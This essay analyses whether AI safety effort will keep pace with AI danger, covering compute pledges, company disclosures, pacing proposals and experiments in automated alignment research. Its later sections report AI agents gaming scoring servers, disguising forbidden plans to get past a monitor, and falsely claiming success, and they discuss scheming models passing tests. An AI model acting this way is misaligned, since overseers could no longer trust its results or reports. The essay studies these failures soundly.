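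That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year.

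Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised computing power would have been a shrinking share of the company's total. The pledge covered a fifth of an amount fixed in 2023, and AI companies' computing power has grown enormously since. If OpenAI's tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 percent of the total by mid-2026.

OpenAI's promise of chips for its safety researchers is the best test so far of whether a public promise raises safety effort, though it involves only one team at one company. The promise failed within a year, while OpenAI's models were improving quickly. A forecaster should count a company's promise as effort only once somebody can check that the researchers have the chips.

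### What companies disclose

In September 2026 Anthropic published some of the figures a forecaster would want. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company report how much of its research AI systems perform, how well people oversee those systems, and how it divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

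Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers. The company in Gan's takeoff scenario starts with 5 percent of all its computing power in safety and 50 percent in capability research, so safety gets about 9 percent of its research computing. If Anthropic used the same fraction of its chips to serve customers, its 6 percent would be about 3.3 percent of its total computing power. Gan's company may therefore start out giving safety a larger share than Anthropic does, even though Anthropic was founded to make AI safe.

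The 6 percent probably understates Anthropic's effort in another way, because safety research tends to use less computing power per researcher than capability research. The share of staff working on safety would help measure that effort, but McAleese's counts for the companies leave out everyone who works on safety part-time.

Data from a single week also can't show a trend, which is what the assumption under test is about. If the share stays at 6 percent, Anthropic's safety computing will still grow as fast as its total computing. If that total grows at the rate Stanford HAI found for notable models, one year at a constant share will add as much safety computing as raising the share from 6 to 20 percent would. But capability research will grow just as fast, so a constant share helps only if safety work gets harder more slowly than its resources grow.

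Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on slowing down. So by its own account, the July figures reflect its choices under competitive pressure. Some of its staff have felt that pressure. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most", as Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports.

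### Why a company makes only a few safety changes at a time

Safety work is limited by more than money and chips. Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin why his team finds it hard to get even obviously useful safety measures into Gemini, the company's main AI model.

DeepMind has to produce one set of *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements. These include following instructions, refusing dangerous requests, speaking many languages and running fast enough to be affordable. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse on any of the other requirements, so people have to test it against all of them. According to Shah, DeepMind could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at any given time.

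Wiblin asked whether this makes it hard to respond quickly when a new danger appears. Shah said that it does to some extent. The company can react faster with filters outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs, but filters can't solve every problem. They seem unlikely to solve the problem of a model that has learned to pursue the wrong goal.

Shah thinks it works better for outsiders to imagine AI companies as apathetic than to treat them as opponents, as many people who worry about AI do. He doesn't mean this literally, since DeepMind has long paid for a safety team that it didn't need to have. But everyone is busy, and a proposal succeeds when it specifies exactly what to do and shows that nothing else will suffer. The outside work he found most useful was Redwood Research's method for comparing ways to monitor a model that might be misaligned.

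This picture changes what growing effort should mean in a forecast. His team now needs more people who will put the obvious measure into the product, and fewer who will look for the ideal one and write a paper about it. Doubling the number of alignment papers would do little to make Gemini safer if the engineers can still make only a few changes per version. But an apathetic company will accept a lot of safety work if somebody else makes it easy to adopt. The rapid growth in outside funding could therefore raise effort inside the companies too, mainly by paying for tested, ready-made measures.

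Apathy is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that competition doesn't change the companies' willingness. Shah described a company with time to check a change against a hundred requirements. If rivals forced that company to release models faster, it could care about safety as much as before and still make fewer safety changes in each version.

### A six-week delay

AI companies responded to danger in 2026, first after an incident and later without one. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", as Axios reports. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but companies still did not seem to be using the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

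On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

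Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. If Lifland is right, the delay probably also shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks.

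Anthropic made a second commitment that could matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for these waiting periods assume that companies keep them up throughout the takeoff:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
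|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait after each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

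In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During each wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughable. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

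These estimates measure how much later the danger arrives, but a forecaster also needs to know how much safety work gets done before then. On that question, the most important part of the announcement may be Anthropic's plan to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety, which attracted less attention and is reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). That is more than all the technical safety researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI together in 2025, and about a sixth of his worldwide count. Many of the engineers may work on security or monitoring instead of alignment research, but if Shah is right that implementation is the bottleneck, safety teams need engineers.

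Outsiders can't yet tell how much of this is a real change. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but it depends on someone being willing to speak out, and a regular public record would be better.

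### Floors, caps and audits

Several proposals would replace voluntary effort with a rule. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. A minimum for safety research could matter a good deal, since roughly tripling the safety share clearly lowers the risk in Gan's scenario.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, pursue the same goal by capping capability research instead. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, while other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Most of the chips taken from capability research would therefore earn money by serving customers, which should make the rule easier for companies to accept than one that left the chips idle or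 gave them all to safety. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by roughly a year. They think this delay is most likely still too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to work on something more durable.

Floors and caps both require someone to measure how companies use their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report this use and that independent auditors check the reports. Without such checks, a company could break almost any rule about AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The OpenAI pledge had neither an agreed way to calculate the 20 percent nor an auditor.

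Safety work is also hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and companies would have an incentive to relabel capability research as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than fail to count real capability research. They suggest that even the exemption for narrow safety work could be dropped if auditors find the definition too hard to apply. A cap on capability research would then also limit the safety research it was supposed to protect.

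Shah is sceptical of firm commitments because researchers change their minds about what works. Two or three years before his interview, many liked the idea of adding alignment research to a model's training text so that the model could help with alignment later. By the time of the interview, many preferred to remove such material, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how people plan to catch it. This is a good argument against tying companies to a particular method, but a much weaker one against requiring a minimum share of computing power, which researchers can redirect as they learn more.

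Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different sort of rule in November, under which companies would adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. He would base the limits partly on *loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not depend on the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make its models much more capable without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

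If companies obeyed such a rule, a forecaster would no longer have to predict how fast safety effort will grow, because capability could not outpace it. The forecast would depend instead on whether the companies obey and whether the milestones measure the right thing. Lifland doubts that the milestones would. Given the present state of risk assessment, he expects people to dispute whether a model is safe enough, and he prefers limits on computing power. These are still only proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for limits, but it says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

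### Who gets the AI researchers

Several companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research once those systems are about as able as human researchers. Even if the systems can do this work, the companies may not assign them to it. AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capability. If it made sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, it would seem to make sense to put most of the human researchers on it today. The companies explain that they have to keep up with their rivals. But when the first company builds a human-level AI researcher, its closest rival will probably be a few months behind, so the company could give the same reason for keeping most of its AI systems on capability.

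A company could answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and human-level ones will be close to it, so it should change its priorities later. This argument is coherent, and the delays of 2026 support it a little. It would be more convincing if the share of effort going to safety were already rising with each model, because a company that finds a six-week delay expensive now will find a long pause more expensive when its AI is worth far more.

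The best reply works even if companies keep their current priorities. Suppose a company keeps giving 5 percent of its resources to alignment. As its AI systems become more capable, that 5 percent produces far more research, and alignment could keep pace even though capability research still gets most of the labour. The share would then matter less than how much each field gains from extra labour, which depends on how much computing power each needs.

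Capability research needs a lot of computing power because its results often have to be tested in large training runs. If AI researchers suddenly became abundant, many of those working on capabilities would have to wait for chips. Much safety research uses smaller experiments, and some of it is pure theory, so extra labour could speed it up more. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI systems multiply the labour in both fields by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. If capability progress speeds up with the square root of labour, it goes 10 times as fast. If safety research depends less on chips and speeds up with labour to the power of 0.75, it goes about 32 times as fast. The speedup in safety research would then be about three times as large, without any change in the company's priorities.

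Safety research may need more chips than that. Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote in 2024 that finding every concept represented inside one of their models would take much more computing power than they had used to train it. Anthropic has long argued that it must build the most advanced models to do safety research on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that theory and small experiments will be enough. If safety research needs as many chips as capability research, the factor of three no longer applies, and the split of computing power matters again.

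The reply also assumes that the 5 percent is fixed. A company might instead fund alignment only where misalignment hurts its products. It would then spend heavily on fixing models that ignore instructions or fall for malicious text on web pages, and very little on dealing with a model that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Its safety effort would depend on the faults that customers notice, whatever the actual danger. Shah expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as capability research, provided the company is "willing to spend compute on it". Audited reports could show whether a company meets that condition if they stated what fraction of its AI researchers' work goes to safety and how that fraction changes from one model to the next.

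## Using AI systems to do alignment research

*Automated alignment research* is alignment research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. It offers the strongest reason to expect safety effort to grow with the danger, because the systems that create the danger would also supply the labour. A company that has built an AI system able to do research can run thousands of copies of it on alignment almost at once, whereas donors give only after they become worried and people need years to become good researchers. Every later improvement in capability also gives the company better researchers. If companies assign enough of this labour to alignment, a forecaster can expect an enormous increase in effort even if nobody becomes more alarmed, but can be much less certain how much of the extra labour would produce knowledge that makes AI safer.

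### How the plan developed

Jan Leike proposed the plan in 2022, while he was at OpenAI. He suspected that a complete solution to alignment might be too hard for humans, so he suggested a smaller goal: an AI system good enough at research, and aligned well enough, to help align more capable systems. He called it a minimum viable product (MVP) for alignment, after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It also would not have to be safe in every situation, because it could do useful research without access to the open internet. Leike thought that alignment had more promising projects than people to work on them, and that automation would let companies use computing power to make up for the shortage.

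The plan relies on people finding it easier to recognise good research than to produce it. If they do, they can ask an AI system for a million ideas and use the best one. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion of the proposal, replied that this ignores the main problem, which is that training a system to produce ideas that look promising to reviewers also rewards it for producing ideas that fool them. Asking for more ideas can make this worse, since the best-looking idea in a million may be wrong in a way no reviewer notices.

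Leike also thought that a system able to do empirical alignment research might speed up capability research first, because empirical alignment research consists mostly of the same tasks as other AI research. But he expected AI companies to automate their research whether or not anybody pursued his plan.

OpenAI's Superalignment team took up the plan in 2023, aiming to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said he expected the AI field to learn to automate the design and running of experiments even without his team's work. He said his team would have to automate the rest, from choosing a research direction to deciding what to try after each result.

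The fullest defence of the plan is Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). It defines an alignment MVP more strictly, as an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anybody who could align a superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have much faster help. People may also be able to build the MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence on their own.

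In a companion essay, Carlsmith explains why it would be dangerous to automate only capability research. AI labour speeds up capability research, which in turn produces better AI labour. Safety research can have a similar loop, in which safe AI systems improve safety methods and those methods let people safely use more capable systems. Carlsmith expects disaster if alignment research still depends on scarce, slow human labour while capability research does not, unless alignment is fairly easy or developers hold back capability for a long time. On this view, much of the automated alignment work is needed just to keep up with the growing danger.

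Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. Some of this research aims to improve a metric, and much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where experiments can show that a hypothesis is wrong. Other alignment questions are conceptual, so people can judge an answer only by thinking about it. The same is true of philosophy and long-range forecasting, which have a much weaker record of settled progress. Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical research first, then using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual research.

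Shah came to a similar conclusion from his own team's work. He told Wiblin that alignment researchers can look at what goes wrong with today's models, forecast what will go wrong with the next few over perhaps a year, and fix it with fairly normal machine learning research. This work closely resembles capability research, so he expects AI to speed up both about equally if companies supply the computing power. He thinks the two kinds of research differ particularly widely today but will differ relatively little by the time AI can automate them. He therefore sees little need to prepare now and would rather adapt then.

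Shah's argument depends on the premise that researchers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear or just before. Someone who expects a superintelligence to fail in ways that no weaker model does would accept that AI can speed up the kind of work he describes, but deny that this is enough.

Leike had moved to Anthropic by the time he reviewed the plan in January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he called himself more optimistic about alignment than ever before. Over the previous year, Anthropic's model Claude had come to write almost all the research code and read most of the transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a team of 75 to 90 people with these tools does as much work as 100 people without them, the tools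 raised each person's output by about 11 to 33 percent. That gain is useful and roughly equal to what the field gains from a year of hiring, but it is far smaller than the explosion in effort promised in the plan.

### Nine agents and one score

Two experiments in 2026 went further and let AI agents run research projects by themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*, training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for humans who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

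The strong model had about eight times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the weak one. Its main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best accuracy is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best accuracy is 80 percent, a PGR of 0.23 means an accuracy of about 65 percent, and a PGR of 0.97 means just over 79 percent.

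Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code on a forum. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training models.

The comparison favours the agents because they spent far more hours on the problem than the two humans could have, and were free to invent methods while the humans tuned old ones. They could also submit unlimited sets of predictions to a server that returned a score, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Results on tasks they had not worked on are better evidence. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical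 answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's training system to try one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The score improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring answers, and suspect that a better attempt might work. Still, this is the study's most important result for a forecast, because safety research reduces risk only if it works on the models that companies deploy.

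People still contributed a good deal. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and achieved only about three times the human score. But agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could plan their own work. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks choosing directions was the only meaningful part humans played, and writes in *Import AI 454* (2026) that the real question is when AI systems will be able to do this effectively too. That leaves out much of the human work, since people also chose a problem with a clear score, built the tests, and caught the agents cheating.

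The agents cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not foreseen. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and trained the student to pick that answer. Others were supposed to judge computer programs but ran them to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but the agents found new tricks after each repair.

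### Ten faults in small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved closer to the everyday work of alignment teams. Their agents tried to train ten known faults out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
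| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
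| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each fault had three to five *benchmarks*, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

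fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.2 on another scores 0.4, instead of the ordinary average of 0.5. If it closes none of the gap on one of them, it scores zero. An agent therefore had to improve the model's behaviour on every benchmark to get a good score.

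For each fault, four agents first wrote a survey of published research. Five more, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper, and submit its code to a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved the code, the agent could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Agents were not allowed to train on the benchmarks or copy a stronger model's behaviour. An evaluator also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

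The agents improved the model on all ten faults. To check that the agents had not just learned to pass the tests, Chen and colleagues hid one additional benchmark per fault from them. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Methods chosen partly for their hidden-benchmark scores also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did better than no training in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system talks to another for several turns and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The results depended heavily on the tests, since the gains did not carry over when agents worked with only one benchmark instead of several.

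Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities.

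This does not show that the agents are better researchers. People normally do this kind of research by seeing a result and trying again, but the humans here could not, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are imprecise, picking the highest also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fair test would give both sides the same number of attempts.

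The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips on which the agents trained and tested their models, but those experiments would cost the same if a human had designed them. On problems with good tests, safety labour could therefore grow very quickly without donors and companies spending more.

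The study also partly answered Clark's question about research directions. The agents got similar results in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although different starting points had helped a great deal in the earlier study. The newer model may need less guidance, or the remedies for these faults may be better known.

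Known remedies played a large part. Every agent could read the survey of human research, and on sycophancy 98 percent of the methods built on one published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single trial on sycophancy, the score fell from 29 to 21 percent of the possible improvement. The agents are evidently good at applying and combining a field's existing ideas. But this is weak evidence of how they would do on a problem for which the field has few good ideas, and many people would describe the alignment of superintelligence that way.

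In one experiment close to Leike's proposal, Chen and colleagues had a model help align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had yet to receive most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. This result is more encouraging than the earlier failure on Sonnet 4. But the agent was optimizing the same kind of audit score that measured its success, and nobody has checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

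A final check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the other 13, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault. The true rate may be higher, because 2.4 percent counts only cheating that the monitors caught. Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also made the final decision on each suspicious case, so the judge may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

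### Work without a benchmark

Both experiments gave the agents a problem that people had already defined and a score that people had already designed. That covers only part of alignment research:

| Kind of alignment work | Evidence from the two experiments |
|---|---|
| Reducing a known fault that benchmarks can measure | Works on small and medium-sized models; one promising trial on an early Claude model |
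| Training a strong model with a weak teacher | Works on small models; no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Finding faults for which nobody has a test | None |
| Finding out whether a model is scheming | None |
| Fixing faults that appear only over days of work | None |
| Designing the tests and scores | None; humans did this |
| Judging whether all the evidence makes a model safe to deploy | None |
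| Conceptual research | None |

The faults include deception and power seeking, but the experiments do not cover scheming. The deception benchmarks measure whether a model lies under pressure during a test. A scheming model would try to behave well then, so it could get an excellent score without any help from the agents. Chen and colleagues began to address this in their tests on larger models by rejecting methods that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

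Slow experiments could also limit how much AI agents speed up alignment research. The agents made fast progress because each attempt took about half an hour. Some faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. An agent could run 336 half-hour experiments in the time it takes to run one that lasts a week. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where researchers can get feedback more easily. This is a reason to doubt Shah's expectation that the two will speed up about equally, though a weaker one if capability research also comes to depend on very long tasks.

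Leike thinks researchers can bring many more areas within reach by finding ways to measure them. Automated audits can measure how well a company's main models behave, and AI systems that play the attacker can measure how well control methods work. For other areas, people could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents work towards it, and fix it whenever they find a way to cheat. If this succeeds, the list of untested work will shrink. But Leike also reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success and made little progress, for reasons his team doesn't fully understand.

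Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If they are right, the number of AI agents doing research is a poor measure of safety effort. A company could run a hundred times as many agents and gain little if the same few people still had to decide what to measure.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

A more serious objection is that automated research could go wrong without anybody noticing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen even if no AI system is scheming. In the plan it considers, developers use each generation of AI to study the next and estimate the probability that the new one is not scheming. If the estimate is reassuring, they deploy the new system and use it to help study its successor. A confident but wrong estimate would lead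 them to deploy a misaligned system.

The estimate depends on judgements that are hard to check. Developers cannot safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much that evidence reveals about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a *hard-to-supervise* task, one with no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

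Human researchers get such questions wrong too, but AI mistakes will probably be harder to spot. If people train a research system on their approval, they correct the errors they notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Alignment methods for a superintelligence may eventually depend on arguments that no human can follow.

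AI models already give misleading accounts of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. People can still catch most such errors easily, because they know what a finished program should do.

Leike has a reasonable answer for the early stages. Human alignment researchers could read and understand the work of an automated researcher of human ability, because it would be in a field they know well. They need only produce a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. That system could then work out how to align a superintelligence, if humans could ever have done so. But the decision to trust the system more than themselves is itself hard to supervise, and they have to get it right before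 they hand over the work.

Even if every individual study is sound, people can combine the results wrongly. Suppose that developers start out thinking a new system is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten studies then each find something that is twice as likely if the system is *not* scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on the same questionable assumption about how AI systems work, they may contain no more information than one study. The odds are then only 2 to 1, and the risk is 33 percent. (These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use the same case of ten papers with a shared assumption.)

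Automation makes this mistake more likely because copies of one model have the same weights and training. A commenter on Leike's essay pointed out that science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a thousand copies of Claude do much less of this. Leike agreed that this is a concern, but replied that humans will keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they can notice repeated errors and instruct the agents to avoid them. This should work for errors that people can recognise, but not for errors that people and AI systems both overlook. Reviewers will also miss more of the recognisable errors if they have to read far more research in the same time.

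Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how science can recover from widespread mistakes. But researchers may discover that they were wrong about a powerful AI system only after deploying it, when it may be too late to recover. Researchers following the alignment plan therefore have to get some of its hardest judgements right the first time.

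Leike expects a more forgiving process, in which automated researchers emerge through many small improvements to current models and developers can adjust their safeguards as they go. Gradual progress gives people more chances to find errors, but a system can also gradually get better at hiding its faults, as discussed under the first link in the chain from danger to lower risk.

Bowkis and colleagues do not conclude that people should give up on automation, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution's attempt at it. The paper considers two main ways of training AI systems to make better judgements on tasks that are hard to supervise. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can confirm that it does without a way to judge the harder task. The other is *scalable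 oversight*, a family of methods for supervising work too difficult for people to judge directly. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that a person can settle a large question by examining one disputed step. Some steps will still need difficult judgements, and existing versions don't handle evidence from studies that share the same assumptions.

Better methods of weak-to-strong supervision might help. Anthropic hopes to use them to train AI researchers to evaluate work that people find hard to judge, which would help agents move from problems they can already work on to ones they can't. Carlsmith's plan, which is to automate empirical research first, relies on the same step. Commercial demand also helps, because other sciences have trouble checking AI-generated research and companies in those fields will pay for solutions. But Carlsmith warns that AI could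 automate capability research before science in general, in which case the solutions would arrive late.

Researchers could measure how serious these errors are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a finished research project whose results are not in their training data, and checking whether they reach the right conclusions. Researchers could also hide mistakes in a large collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find. Until somebody has done this on a large scale, a forecaster cannot know how far to discount automated research. The extra research could in principle increase the risk, if a thousand reassuring but flawed studies led a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have held back for lack of evidence.

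### Whether intelligence is what limits progress

The objections so far accept that more capable AI systems would at least produce more alignment research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, challenges what it calls the "big" claim, that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable AI systems are and will therefore become more productive as the risks grow. Some forecasters infer from this claim that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that useful automated research depends mainly on institutional capacity, and that structural barriers will hold it back even when AI systems are intelligent enough.

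Events inside AI companies give this argument some support. Having more intelligence available would not have led OpenAI's leaders to give the Superalignment team the chips they had promised, and more new ideas would mostly add to the safety changes that Shah's team has yet to make to Gemini.

A simple formula from computer science, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much such barriers could matter. If a fraction *h* of the work still proceeds at human speed and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then

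overall speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose AI makes alignment work 100 times as fast, except for the fifth of the time that people spend getting access to models, obtaining approval and persuading product teams to adopt the results. The whole process becomes 4.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 5. If the human part takes up 5 percent of the time instead, the same 100-fold speedup makes the whole process about 17 times as fast. Forecasters who disagree about *h*, the human share, can therefore expect very different amounts of safety progress from the same AI system.

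Leike's experience suggests that *h* could be small for the research itself. He says that decisions requiring research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) take up very little of his team's time, so automating the engineering would help enormously even if humans kept making those decisions. But his estimate doesn't cover what happens around the research, which is mostly what the institutional argument is about.

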